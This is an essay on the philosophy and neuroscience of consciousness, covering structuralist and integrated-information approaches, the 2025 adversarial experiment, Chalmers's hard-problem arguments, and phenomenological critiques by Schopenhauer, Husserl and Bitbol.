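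The structuralist position gives researchers a test for neural correlates. If activity in some area goes along with colour experience but doesn't preserve the arrangement of colours, it is only statistically associated with the experience and isn't its neural correlate. The position also implies that nobody can find the correlate of a single shade of red in isolation, because a neural state counts as the state for that shade only within the whole system. It implies too that red-green colour-blind people experience *every* colour differently from other people, including the blues and yellows they can name correctly. The failure to match colours without labels is to be expected if this is true, but it isn't independent support, because it shows only that the relations between colours differ. It follows that the blues feel different only if one already accepts the structuralists' first claim.

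Lyre goes further than the joint paper and argues that experience reduces to the brain. His argument requires that it be impossible, in the strongest sense, for experience to differ while the brain stays the same. He admits that his only argument for this requirement is that it suits the scientific spirit of the programme. He also says that structuralism concerns what someone is conscious *of*, not what makes a state conscious at all, and so can never fully solve the hard problem.

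Kleiner supports using mathematics here but urges caution. He separates *structural* work, which uses mathematical maps to describe experience, from *structuralist* work, which claims that an experience can be identified by its place on the map alone. Structural work is neutral between physicalism, dualism and idealism, so the ring in V4 is compatible with every side of the dispute over production. A production theorist can say that V4 generates colours in this arrangement, and a transmission theorist can say that it shapes them into this arrangement, as the vocal cords shape breath in James's comparison.

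Kleiner also thinks nobody has justified the assumption that the brain must mirror experience. The program for a computer game determines everything that appears on the screen, yet nothing in the code is laid out like the scene. If the brain relates to colour in the same way, the true correlate may have no ring in it, and Fink's test would reject it. Kleiner adds that a match between two maps explains less than it seems to, because researchers need both maps before they can compare them. The match doesn't tell them how colour experience would have differed if the brain had been different. This is fair, but the ring in V4 still needs some explanation, and the mirroring assumption provides one.

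Finally, the structure of experience has to be measured, and different ways of measuring similarity produce differently shaped colour maps. Any claim that a brain area "has the structure of colour experience" therefore depends on the method used. Fink and colleagues accept this, and also that a very simple structure, such as the contrast between hungry and full, could turn up almost anywhere in the brain.

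A neural arrangement can also match the structure of experience without affecting behaviour, just as a colour chart locked in a drawer has the right structure but doesn't affect anybody's similarity ratings. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) argues that the arrangement has to influence behaviour in a way that preserves its structure, since researchers know the structure of experience only through what people say and do. To show that V4's ring does this, researchers would have to disturb it and see whether the ratings shift to match.

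### Experience as a cause-effect structure

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory makes a much stronger claim than structuralism. It holds that an experience *is* a structure of causes and effects within the brain. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi give the current version in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (August 2026). They start from properties that they think every experience has, such as being unified and having parts, and ask what a physical system would need in order to have the matching causal properties. The amount of consciousness corresponds to a quantity, Φ (phi), which measures how far the system's power over itself exceeds that of its separate parts. The quality of the experience corresponds to the shape of the whole causal structure.

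The best-developed example is the feeling of space. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) ask the reader to imagine looking at a large dark screen. A dashed oval appears to the left, then two ovals that overlap, then one inside another. When dozens appear at once, the viewer can't say where each one was but still sees that they fill the screen. Ellia and colleagues conclude that space feels extended before anyone picks out or reports a region of it, and that the screen already consists of countless possible regions, each here or there, inside some regions and overlapping others.

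Grasso and colleagues then look for the same relations among causes and effects. In a row of cells lettered A to G, each cell might affect its neighbours in both directions. The present state of C, D and E together then limits what those three cells were probably doing a moment ago and will probably do next. In the theory, this corresponds to one region of felt space, and the group D, E, F corresponds to another. The regions overlap because both groups include D and E. They join into a larger region because the group C, D, E, F contains both groups and nothing more. If the cells affected each other in one direction only, each group's causes and effects would fall on different cells, and Grasso and colleagues think the structure would feel like time passing. The early visual cortex has roughly the two-way wiring that their account of space requires.

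Grasso and colleagues say much less about colour. People can't introspect the parts of redness as they can the parts of a screen, so the researchers propose to work backwards from small, densely connected groups of neurons. They call this an open research programme. The theory has hardly begun to explain colour, which is where maps of similarity work best.

The account of space does not establish the identity either. It shows that cells wired in a grid have relations like those of felt space, but a street plan also has regions that overlap and contain one another. A defender of transmission could accept this match as readily as the ring in V4. Grasso and colleagues argue that the identity would be the best explanation of many such matches, much as chemists identify water with H<sub>2</sub>O. They have worked out accounts of space and time in some detail, but of objects only in part.

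### Can anyone test it?

In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience, mainly because they thought its central claims could not be tested. One practical reason for thinking so is that working out a system's causal structure requires considering every group of units in it. Ten units form 1,023 groups, and forty form more than a trillion. Grasso and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is still not feasible for real brains.

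Adrien Doerig and colleagues challenged integrated information theory in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019). For any network whose signals loop back on themselves, engineers can in principle build a larger network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The theory says the looped network is conscious and the one without loops is not. But both would press the same buttons and give the same answer to "What do you see?", so no experiment that relies on their responses could show that the theory is right about them. Supporters answer that they test the theory on people, who everyone agrees are conscious, and only then extend it to systems less like us. Scientists usually proceed this way, and the argument doesn't apply to predictions about human brains.

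A small injury to the visual cortex can leave a blind patch, and Grasso and colleagues predict that the space around the patch will appear warped, because the regions on either side become neighbours. Researchers are testing this now. The theory also predicts that the cortex should respond to direct stimulation in a more complex way when people are awake or dreaming than when they are in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia. Doctors have used a measure of this kind to assess unresponsive patients.

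Grasso and colleagues expect that changing the causal structure will change the experience even if the brain's activity and the person's behaviour stay comparable, and they say that failing to find this would count against the theory. For this to be a test, "behaviour" can't include what the person says about the experience. If a person's reports also stayed the same, nobody could tell that their felt space had warped. Because the theory can fail this test, calling it pseudoscience goes too far. But finding that felt space had warped would support the claim that it depends on the brain's wiring, which is weaker than the claim that it is identical with a causal structure.

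### The contest of 2025

The largest test so far set integrated information theory against *global neuronal workspace theory*. According to the second theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain suddenly amplifies the information ("ignition") and broadcasts it widely, above all through the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the design and on what would count as a failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

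The 256 volunteers looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Researchers measured blood oxygen in the brains of 120 volunteers, recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and used electrodes inside the skull in 34. In each block, volunteers watched for two particular images, such as one face and one object, so faces and objects mattered to the task in some blocks but not in others. This let the researchers look for activity that accompanied seeing an image whether or not the image mattered to the task.

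| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does activity reveal what someone sees? | Best at the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both, but the prefrontal cortex revealed little about which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the image stays on? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the image appears and again when it goes | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the image, and there was generally no ignition at the end |
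| Which areas fall into step? | Early and later visual areas, throughout | Later visual areas and the prefrontal cortex | No lasting link at the back, and some link between frontal and early visual areas |

In recordings from electrodes inside the skull, a program trained to tell faces from objects was right more than 95 per cent of the time using activity from the back of the cortex, for roughly as long as the image lasted. Using prefrontal activity, it was right for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, and then about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The weak prefrontal signal for orientation matters for Fink's test because a volunteer sees which way a face is turned. If the prefrontal cortex doesn't carry that difference, it may help make the experience possible without being the correlate of its content.

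Each theory failed on a point its supporters had called important. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that poor instruments are unlikely to explain the missing ignition, since the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the images appeared. The consortium declined to name a winner, and supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data.

Ferrante and colleagues say the mathematical core of each theory is hard to test directly, so they tested each theory's claims about where and when the brain carries the contents of experience. Supporters could drop the claims that failed and keep the core. The images were easy to see and volunteers saw them all, so the experiment compared one conscious content with another rather than consciousness with its absence. It tested proposed neural correlates, and none of its possible outcomes would have favoured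 production over transmission.

*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in mice and non-human primates. Experimenters can silence chosen cells far more precisely in an animal than in a person, so they can test whether the activity matters as well as where it occurs. But a mouse can't say whether two colours look alike, so the researchers will have to infer what it sees from its behaviour.

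## Arguments that the existence of experience is left unexplained

Many philosophers think that even a perfect match between the brain and the structure of experience would leave the existence of experience unexplained. They think physical science offers the wrong kind of explanation, so more experiments would not help.

### From structure to more structure

Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, gave the reasoning that philosophers now call the structure-and-dynamics argument:

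1. Physical accounts describe the world in terms of structure and dynamics.
2. From facts about structure and dynamics, only more facts about structure and dynamics follow.
3. Facts about experience are not only facts about structure and dynamics.
4. So the facts about experience do not all follow from a physical account.

*Structure* means how things are arranged and how their states relate, and *dynamics* means how these change over time. Physicists describe mass, for example, by how strongly an object resists a push and how strongly it attracts other objects. A conclusion *follows* if a perfect reasoner could work it out without further observation. Someone who knew the position of every molecule in a pond, and the relevant laws, could work out that the pond will freeze tonight, because freezing is a matter of molecules settling into an arrangement.

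Brain scientists describe cells, connections, currents and firing rates, which are all structure and dynamics. If the argument is sound, these descriptions can explain the order of the colours but not everything about seeing them. The argument doesn't favour the transmission theory, because a physicist who described a field that brains receive would also be describing structure and dynamics.

### Levine's gap, Jackson's Mary and the zombies

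Three well-known arguments support the claim that experience is more than structure and dynamics. In 1983 the philosopher Joseph Levine compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres. Molecular motion explains everything heat does, such as boiling water and expanding metal, and seems to leave nothing about heat unexplained. The firing of nerve fibres may likewise explain why an injured person cries out and pulls away. But pain also feels a certain way, and the firing doesn't make it clear why pain should feel like that, or like anything. Levine called this the *explanatory gap*. He concluded only that we can't explain pain as we explain heat, not that pain is non-physical.

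In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. If so, the physical facts did not include everything. Broad had made a similar point in 1925 with an archangel who knows all of chemistry but can't work out what ammonia smells like. Chalmers mentions a partial real-life counterpart to Mary, Knut Nordby, a Norwegian biologist who had no cones in his retinas and studied the physiology of colour vision.

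Some physicalists reply that Mary gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red, much as people gain an ability when they learn to ride a bicycle. But she can also reason from what she has learned, for example that if red looks like *this*, then it looks like this to her neighbour as well, and people reason in that way from facts rather than skills. Jackson himself later rejected the argument, though most philosophers still think physicalists have to answer it.

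A *zombie*, in philosophy, is an exact physical copy of a person that has no experience. It still talks, winces and insists that it is conscious. Chalmers claims that the idea contains no contradiction, though he doesn't think that zombies exist or could exist under our laws of nature. By contrast, nobody can consistently describe a world that has all our molecules in the same places but no water. If the physical facts implied that there is experience, the idea of a zombie should be contradictory in the same way.

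Chalmers further argues that what we can conceive without contradiction is possible in some world, and that if zombies are possible, physicalism is false. Both steps are controversial, but the weaker claim that experience is unexplained doesn't depend on them.

Not all three arguments concern the existence of experience. Mary already knows that experience exists, because she has seen grey walls and felt hungry. She doesn't know what seeing red is like. That is enough for the structure-and-dynamics argument, which needs only one fact about experience that isn't structural. Anyone who says that the *existence* of experience is unexplained has to rely on zombies, or on the part of Levine's gap that concerns why pain feels like anything at all.

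The zombie argument is vulnerable because people can be wrong about what they can conceive. Someone may think they can imagine a largest prime number until they see the proof that there isn't one. The philosopher Patricia Churchland thinks our inability to see how experience could be physical is a fact about our psychology, and that further science may change this. Colin McGinn thinks an explanation exists but human minds may be unable to grasp it.

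Chalmers replies that a hidden proof would need an intermediate step. Suppose someone says that brain activity explains how the brain represents a red cup, and that seeing the cup is just representing it in the right way. If "represents" means that the brain responds suitably to the cup, then brain activity explains the representing, but the representing doesn't explain the experience. If it means having an experience of the cup, then the representing explains the experience, but nobody has explained the representing. This reply shows why the usual candidates fail, but it doesn't prove that no intermediate step exists.

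### A loophole in the definition of space

Whether only structure follows from structure depends on what "structure" means. Stoljar, in *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, first considers the simplest reading, on which structural facts are facts about relations. On this reading, every premise of the argument fails. Nothing prevents physicists from describing properties that are not relations. The distances between points are relations, but they imply the shape of the region the points make up, and a shape is not a relation. And some facts about experience are about relations, such as the fact that one pain is worse than another.

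Chalmers's own definition is more careful. As Roelofs (2018), in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, reports it, a fact is structural if we can restate it using only terms for space and time, laws of nature, mathematics and logic. But Chalmers has also suggested that we understand spatial words partly through experience, so that "round" means, roughly, having whatever property normally causes experiences of roundness. Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers noticed that the two ideas conflict. Applied to a cup, the reasoning runs like this:

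1. The cup is round.
2. To be round is to have the property that is the normal cause of experiences of roundness.
3. The cup's property causes what it is the normal cause of.
4. So there has been, or will be, an experience of roundness.

The first and third lines seem to be purely structural, and the second is a definition, so a fact about experience seems to follow from structure after all. The third line is necessary because something can be the normal cause of an effect without producing it everywhere. For example, a mushroom that normally causes a peculiar kind of vision could exist in a world where no one had evolved to eat it.

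Roelofs's repair depends on that third line. In a world with cups but no minds, the cups are still round, because they have the property that causes experiences of roundness in our world. To infer that experiences occur in that world, we have to add that the property has the same effects in both worlds, which is a comparison between worlds. Roelofs therefore restricts the premise to the claim that facts about the structure of one world, on their own, never imply facts about experience in that same world.

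He defends the restriction with an example about tortoises. Suppose one shape mostly belongs to happy tortoises in our world, and we name it the T-shape. The claim "in some other world, the T-shape belongs to whatever it mostly belongs to here" looks like pure geometry, yet it implies that the other world contains happy tortoises. Nobody would conclude that geometry can explain happiness. Ebbers extends her objection to words like "electron", whose definitions also mention observations, and argues that a zombie world could not contain electrons. Roelofs replies that our words get their meaning in our world, and we can use them to describe a world where nobody observes anything.

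In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers admits that his functionalism about space and time seems to conflict with his view that zombies are conceivable. The solution he prefers distinguishes the everyday concept of space, which partly concerns how space appears to us, from the concept in physics, which concerns only its role in physical laws. The argument about experience needs the physics concept. Chalmers adds that the argument would also work if the physical facts failed to imply that a certain dog is conscious, and defining space in terms of human experience implies nothing about the dog.

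The counterexample shows that Chalmers's premise needed better wording, but it doesn't explain experience, because its definition of "round" already included experience. *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited* (Mărăşoiu, 2020) objects that truths about ordinary objects such as cups are physical but not purely structural, and this objection may have a similar problem. If these truths are not structural because they include how cups look, they can't explain why cups look any way at all.

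### Could a different physics help?

Stoljar hopes that physics is incomplete, and that an ideal physics would describe properties of a kind we haven't thought of. He calls this position Nagelian monism, after Thomas Nagel. Chalmers answers that physicists introduce new properties to explain how things move and interact, and that structure and dynamics always seem to be enough for that. Relativity and quantum mechanics changed the structures that physicists describe, but still described structures. Chalmers's generalisation fits physics well so far, though he can't prove that it will always hold. Anyone who rejects it can't yet say what the alternative would be like.

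Another possibility is that physicists correctly describe what matter does but leave out what it is in itself, and that its inner nature accounts for experience. Philosophers call this *Russellian monism*, after Bertrand Russell. On this view, experience doesn't follow from structure, but its source is still the matter of the brain. Chalmers takes the view seriously. Alter and Pereboom argue that people drawn to it can restate the structure-and-dynamics argument without assuming that physics is entirely structural.

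### Phenomenal structuralism

The premise that experience is not only structure would be false if the opposite view, *phenomenal structuralism*, were true. Researchers who compare colour maps with brain maps sometimes come close to this view. Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, tests it on a simplified model in which someone's whole experience is a flat field of colours. Two numbers give each place in the field, and three more give the colour there, one for red against green, one for blue against yellow and one for brightness. Each number runs from −1 to 1. A complete list of these numbers then describes the whole experience.

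How much the list leaves out depends on what we say about the numbers. If we say only that they measure dimensions of some experience, they might describe a pattern of sounds instead of colours. If we say that three of them measure colour, but not which is which, then (1, 0, 1) could be a bright red or a bright blue, depending on whether the red or the blue scale comes first. If we say that the first number measures how red the experience is, we identify the experience only for readers who already know what red looks like.

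The real colour map is uneven, so its shape would distinguish red from blue, as it did in the case of swapped colours. But Mary could learn the map's exact shape in her room and still not know what red looks like. Chalmers concludes that Mary could understand any truly structural description, so every such description leaves something out.

In *Structural qualia*, Loorits (2014) defends structuralism by proposing that redness only seems simple. Following Crick and Koch, Loorits suggests that an experience of red consists of a vast network of unconscious associations with red things, partly acquired and partly inherited. Small groups of perhaps 100 to 1,000 neurons would represent each aspect of the experience. On this view, we don't notice the network, so we mistake it for a simple quality. If that were right, explaining the network would explain the redness.

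The proposal could well explain why red seems warm or alarming, and why people find it hard to describe. But by Loorits's own account the associations are unconscious, and the brain has many networks of unconscious associations that don't feel like anything. Loorits still has to explain why this network feels like something. A consistent structuralist would say instead that Mary learns no new fact when she sees red, which brings the view close to illusionism.

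### The illusionist reply

Illusionists deny that experience has special inner qualities, but they accept that people see, suffer and talk about their feelings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this kind of view for decades, and Keith Frankish gave it its current name in 2016. On this view, the brain tracks its own activity in a simplified way, and so represents its states as having private, indescribable qualities they lack. The brain's structure and dynamics may then explain why we believe in such qualities.

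People often object to illusionism that an illusion is itself an experience, so somebody has to be having it. Illusionists reply that experience "seems" to exist only in the sense that we wrongly judge that it does. A faulty fuel gauge can indicate a full tank when the tank is empty, and nobody thinks the gauge has experiences.

Illusionists draw their best argument against Chalmers from his own example of the zombie, a physical copy of a person that has no experience. A zombie insists that it has an inner life that physics can't explain, and it does so only because of what its neurons do. Our neurons do the same things, so we would be just as convinced whether or not we were right, which is a reason to distrust the conviction. Chalmers answers that a full account of why people *say* they are conscious would remove an outside observer's reason to believe them, but not the reason each person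 has in their own case. Illusionists will reply that the account explains away this first-person certainty too.

There seems to be no neutral way to settle this. Someone with toothache has better evidence that it hurts than most people have for any theory of the mind, so it is reasonable to ask for a very strong argument before giving up the belief that it hurts. So far, illusionists have mostly argued that their kind of account is possible. Their position would be much stronger if they could show in detail which brain processes make people believe in inner qualities, and could change the belief by changing those processes.

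### Identity theory and the concepts we use

Identity theorists usually accept that Mary learns something and that zombies are conceivable. They say the gap lies in our concepts. We can think about the same event in two ways, as "this feeling" or as a pattern of firing cells, and reasoning alone won't take us from one to the other. On this view, when Mary leaves her room, she learns a new way to think about a fact she already knew. Similarly, people knew about water before they knew about H<sub>2</sub>O, though the two are the same substance.

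David Papineau adds that identities don't need an explanation. We can explain why people once thought that Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were two men, but nobody needs to explain why Twain is Clemens. If pain is a certain kind of brain activity, it makes no sense to ask why the activity comes with pain.

Chalmers thinks that identifying pain with a brain state is unlike identifying water with H<sub>2</sub>O. Someone who knew all the physical facts could work out that the stuff in rivers and taps is H<sub>2</sub>O, because it does everything that water does, but they could not work out in the same way that a brain state is pain. The identity theorist has to accept that link as a basic fact. Elsewhere in science, the basic links are laws of nature, which connect different things, and Chalmers calls treating such a link as an identity "more akin to theft than to honest toil". Ned Block and Robert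 Stalnaker reply that we can't deduce the facts about water from physics alone either, because we also have to weigh simplicity. If they are right, experience is less of a special case than Chalmers thinks.

Identity theorists may also try to explain why only experience leaves us with two unconnected concepts. Brian Loar suggested that we have concepts for recognising our own experiences directly, without describing them. In a 2007 paper, Chalmers objected with a dilemma. If a zombie could have concepts with the same special feature, the feature doesn't explain how we come to know what red is like, since the zombie doesn't know. If a zombie could not have them, physics doesn't explain the feature, so an explanatory gap remains. Identity theorists can reply that the feature is physical even though we can't deduce it from physics, but then they rely on the identity they set out to defend.

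Identity theorists and Chalmers therefore agree that we can't derive facts about experience from facts about the brain, but disagree about whether this reveals something about the world or only about us. Identity theory has the advantage of needing fewer kinds of thing, but it doesn't provide the kind of explanation that Levine found missing.

### Seth's "real problem"

In *Being You* (2021), Seth sets aside the question of why there is experience and takes up what he calls the "real problem", which is to explain, predict and control the properties of experience in terms of processes in the brain and body. A cup, for example, seems to have a back that we can't see. Seth suggests that this is because the brain predicts how the cup would look if we walked round it. Some people see colours when they read letters, but usually don't take the colours to be real features of the page, perhaps because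 the brain makes no such predictions about them. This account goes further than a list of correlates because it offers a reason why an experience has one property and lacks another.

Seth hopes that the hard problem will fade as such explanations accumulate. Many biologists once thought that living things needed a vital force, and the idea lost its appeal as they explained reproduction, metabolism and growth one at a time. Chalmers had already answered this comparison in 1995. He argued that believers in a vital force doubted that mechanisms could do what living things do, and gave up the idea once biologists showed how they could. They had introduced the force as an explanation, so they could drop it when they had a better one, but experience is one of the things we want to explain. Broad believed that life needed a non-mechanical explanation, but still thought that being alive meant no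 more than behaving in certain ways. He did not think this of experience.

Chalmers is right about the difference, but Seth's hope is partly a prediction about what people will find puzzling, and arguments can't refute that. People might stop asking the question because they understand the answer or because they have lost interest in it. Seth's research doesn't depend on which happens. Chalmers agreed, in a note he added to *Phenomenal Structuralism* in 2022, that the core of a science of consciousness concerns the structure of experience. The two would run similar experiments but disagree about what the results left unexplained.

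### Why is there anything at all?

*The sounds of science* (Alexander, Allen and colleagues, 2019) includes an essay by Roland Allen and Suzy Lidström that gives the hard problem "the same status" as the question of why there is something rather than nothing. Physicists can't answer that question, and few people count this against physics. Allen and Lidström first argue that a full science of the brain would leave no further problem. We would know red both by experiencing it and by describing the brain, and science would give the correspondence between the two. But this correspondence is what puzzled Levine. Allen and Lidström then allow that a deeper physics might explain the correspondence, or that the question might have no meaning for creatures like us.

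Chalmers uses a similar comparison, but to propose that we take experience as basic and look for the basic laws that govern it. Physics doesn't explain why there is matter, yet physicists have excellent theories of it. When nineteenth-century physicists found that they couldn't explain electromagnetism mechanically, they took charge as basic and looked for its laws.

The comparison with the universe is imperfect, because experience exists in some places and not in others. As far as we know, a waking brain has it and a kettle doesn't, and it seems to stop in dreamless sleep. We can appeal to the brain and everything else in the world to explain why a brain has experience, whereas there is nothing else to appeal to when we ask why anything exists. So even if the existence of the universe is left unexplained, we still need to explain why experience occurs where it does.

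The laws that Chalmers has in mind would answer that question if someone found them. They would determine, for instance, which kinds of activity come with experience. We could still ask why those laws hold, but we can ask the same about gravity. So if experience is a basic feature of the world, it is not unusual in having no explanation for its existence. Laws connecting experience with brains would still be strange. In 1959 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that they would tie a simple sensation to an arrangement of billions of cells, whereas the basic laws of physics concern simple things.

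The other theories treat the question of why experience exists at all differently. Idealists hold that it is the same question as why anything exists, but they have to explain why experience presents such an orderly physical world. Identity theorists hold that some physical processes are experiences, so a universe that contains those processes needs nothing more for experience to exist. The transmission theory doesn't help answer the question unless it is combined with one of these views, because a source outside the brain would explain how experience gets into a person but not why there is any in the source.

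### Explanations without mechanisms

Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, argue that scientists should explain experience but may be looking for the wrong kind of explanation. Most of their paper concerns integrated information theory, whose supporters hold that experience exists most fundamentally and that physical things exist only in relation to it. Yet these supporters explain experience by the causes and effects among physical units, so they explain the more basic thing by the less basic. Signorelli and colleagues compare this to explaining the height of a flagpole by the length of its shadow. We could calculate either from the other, but only the height explains the length.

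They suggest that explanations of experience might work by stating constraints, as some mathematical explanations do. The city of Königsberg had seven bridges linking four areas of land, and its citizens wondered whether anyone could cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk. Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could. Walkers use two bridges each time they pass through an area, one to arrive and one to leave, so at most two areas, those where the walk starts and ends, can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg, all four did. Euler's proof explains why every attempt failed without describing the physical details of the walkers or the city.

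Signorelli and colleagues want to look for constraints like this in experience itself, by interviewing many people in detail and finding the features their experiences share. They criticise integrated information theory for relying on what a few theorists find obvious. They also want to study how an organism's overall organisation constrains its parts, since organisms must maintain themselves to survive. These are sensible suggestions, and the interviews could provide better evidence about the structure of experience than ratings of colour samples.

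Mathematical explanations don't show why there is experience. Euler's proof is about how bridges connect areas of land, so it is entirely structural. If Chalmers is right that only structure follows from structure, a mathematical explanation will run into the same limit as a mechanistic one. Signorelli and colleagues seem to accept this. They compare explaining experience with stating the rules of football, which describe the game without explaining why the players run, and they suggest that a theory that takes experience as basic doesn't need to explain it by a mechanism. The claim that experience is basic because every explanation presupposes somebody's experience is a separate argument.

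### How opinion divides

David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020 and published the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They invited 7,685 people, mostly in philosophy departments in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 took part. The percentages include both those who accepted a view and those who leaned towards it.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% |
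| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62%, no 30% |
| Which theory of consciousness is right? | Functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5% |

*Functionalism* is the view that mental states are defined by what they do, and *eliminativism* is the view that consciousness doesn't exist. If the same people had answered the first two questions, at least 14 per cent would have to believe both that the mind is physical and that there is a hard problem. These beliefs are consistent, and Levine held roughly this position. A little over a third said that zombies are conceivable but not possible, which was the most popular answer and is also the view of identity theorists who rely on concepts.

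Less is known about scientists' views. Jolien Francken and colleagues surveyed 166 people at the 2018 and 2019 meetings of the main scientific association for consciousness research, and published the results in 2022. The respondents disagreed considerably about how to define and study consciousness, though a majority thought machines could have it. People who attend such meetings already believe that science can make progress on consciousness, so they are unlikely to represent neuroscientists in general.

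Surveys of philosophers show that neither belief in a hard problem nor physicalism is a fringe view. The results are a poor guide to which view is true, because the respondents had mostly read the same arguments and had no decisive evidence. Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

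## Whether the object side of experience comes before the subject side

Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether the mind is physical. Anyone who asks this already assumes a physical world and wants to know where experience fits into it. Proponents of the production and transmission theories usually make the same assumption, since they start with a brain and ask how experience comes from it or through it. But people know brains only through experience. Some philosophers conclude that both groups have the order wrong, because they explain the subject side of experience by something that belongs to the object side.

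### Schopenhauer and the first eye

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argued in *The World as Will and Representation* (1818) that materialism presupposes the knowledge it tries to explain. He thought that materialism was the most consistent of the systems that begin with objects. A materialist starts with matter in its simplest state, works upwards through mechanics, chemistry and plants to animals, and arrives at knowledge last. Schopenhauer wrote that we should laugh like the gods on Olympus at this point, because the matter at the start was already matter as somebody perceives and understands it. He compared the materialist to Baron Münchhausen, who in the tall story pulls himself and his horse out of the water by his own pigtail.

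Schopenhauer held that there is "no object without a subject", but he did not think the subject comes first. He thought there could be no subject without something to perceive or think about, and he mocked his contemporary J. G. Fichte for trying to derive the world from the self. In his view, causes connect objects only with other objects. An impact can cause a crater, but a perceiver and what she perceives are not related as cause and effect. If he is right, asking whether the brain causes experience mistakenly treats the subject as another object that can have causes.

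Schopenhauer saw the difficulty. Plants existed before fish, fish before land animals, and lifeless matter before them all, so the world had a long history before the first eye opened. Yet on his principle that whole history depended on the first eye, even if it belonged to an insect. He answered, following Kant, that time is only a form in which things appear to a subject. The world the first eye saw already had a past without a beginning, but that past did not take place in a time outside knowledge. He did think that something exists apart from subjects and objects. He called it will, and held that it is not in space or time.

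If "object" means a thing that is appearing to someone, Schopenhauer's slogan is right, because an object then needs a subject just as a passenger needs a vehicle. But a rock may have existed before anyone saw it, just as a passenger existed before she got on the bus. Schopenhauer would reply that we can't think of the unseen rock without bringing in a thinker. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley had argued similarly, challenging his readers to conceive of a tree that nobody was conceiving of. Nobody can do this, but that shows only that every thought has a thinker. Someone can think "there are trees that nobody has ever thought of" and be right, although she can't give an example.

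Schopenhauer also created a problem for his own view by describing space, time and causality as functions of the brain. The historian Eduard Zeller later pointed out that this is circular, because a brain is an object in space and so would have to exist before there was any space for it to be in.

### Husserl's paradox

Edmund Husserl founded *phenomenology*, the study of experience as it appears to the person who has it. In *The Crisis of European Sciences*, which he wrote in the 1930s, he described the paradox that human beings are both subjects for the world and objects in it. A surgeon looking at a patient's exposed brain is a subject to whom the brain and the whole operating theatre appear. She is also an object in that theatre, with a brain much like her patient's.

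One way to ease the paradox is to separate two meanings of "depends". Bitbol (2021), in *The Tangled Dialectic of Body and Consciousness*, says that for a natural scientist, consciousness depends on the brain because experiences vary with events there. For a phenomenologist, the brain depends on consciousness because people form the idea of a brain as one lasting object by combining many separate views, touches and measurements. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns effects such as those of a head injury on experience, and the second concerns how something comes to count as a brain for us.

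Husserl began with experience because no later discovery can change how things seemed to us. We see a cup from one side at a time, and each view leads us to expect others. If we walk round it and find a painted board, we were wrong about the cup, but it is still true that we seemed to see one. Husserl therefore recommended suspending our belief in the world for purposes of study and describing only how things appear, which he called the *epoché*.

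As a method, this does not require claiming that the world depends on anyone. Husserl went further and called his philosophy a kind of idealism, though Bitbol takes the term to name something the phenomenologist does, not a theory of what the world consists of.

### Bitbol's argument from objectivity

In his 2008 paper, Bitbol developed Husserl's idea into an argument about how scientists make their knowledge objective. They first set aside whatever observers can't agree on, such as personal tastes or the mood a place evokes, and then keep the relations that everyone can agree on and use for prediction. Bitbol calls what they keep a "structural residue" of experience. At its most abstract it is mathematical, but it also includes general statements, for example that brains consist of neurons and supporting cells.

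His main example is temperature. Early investigators judged heat by touch, by the colours of hot metal and by the way liquids boil or expand. They hardly distinguished heat from temperature, or either from the feeling of hotness. If someone judged by touch that a liquid was hot, others could dispute it with other evidence, and the feeling could equally count against that evidence. Later investigators made thermometers from glass tubes filled with liquid, using the freezing and boiling points of water to fix a scale. This let them put temperatures in a strict order, and reading a scale replaced judging by touch. Once they had also separated heat from temperature, they could explain why touch misleads. How hot a thing feels depends on how heat passes between it and the skin, and on the state of the person's body.

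After that, reports of warmth counted as merely subjective. Someone who says "I feel hot" in a room at 5 degrees Celsius doesn't contradict the thermometer, but someone who says the room is hotter than the boiling point of alcohol does. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, Bitbol compares statements about feelings to a cogwheel that turns without driving the rest of the machine. He thinks dualists and reductionists have both forgotten how this came about. Dualists mistake two kinds of statement for two kinds of thing. Reductionists treat the fact that we trust the thermometer over the feeling as a sign that the feeling is really something objective. But the science still depends on experience, because somebody has to read the thermometer.

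Bitbol then argues that the residue can't explain the experience it came from. Scientific concepts are relational throughout, since electric charge, chemical valence and biological function all concern how one thing affects or responds to others. He calls experience "absolute", meaning that there is no difference between its appearing and its being real. He therefore thinks it is a category mistake to look for the source of something absolute among relations. Some researchers expect that ever closer matches between brain and experience, like those for colour, will close the explanatory gap between the two. Bitbol compares them to a walker who expects to reach the horizon.

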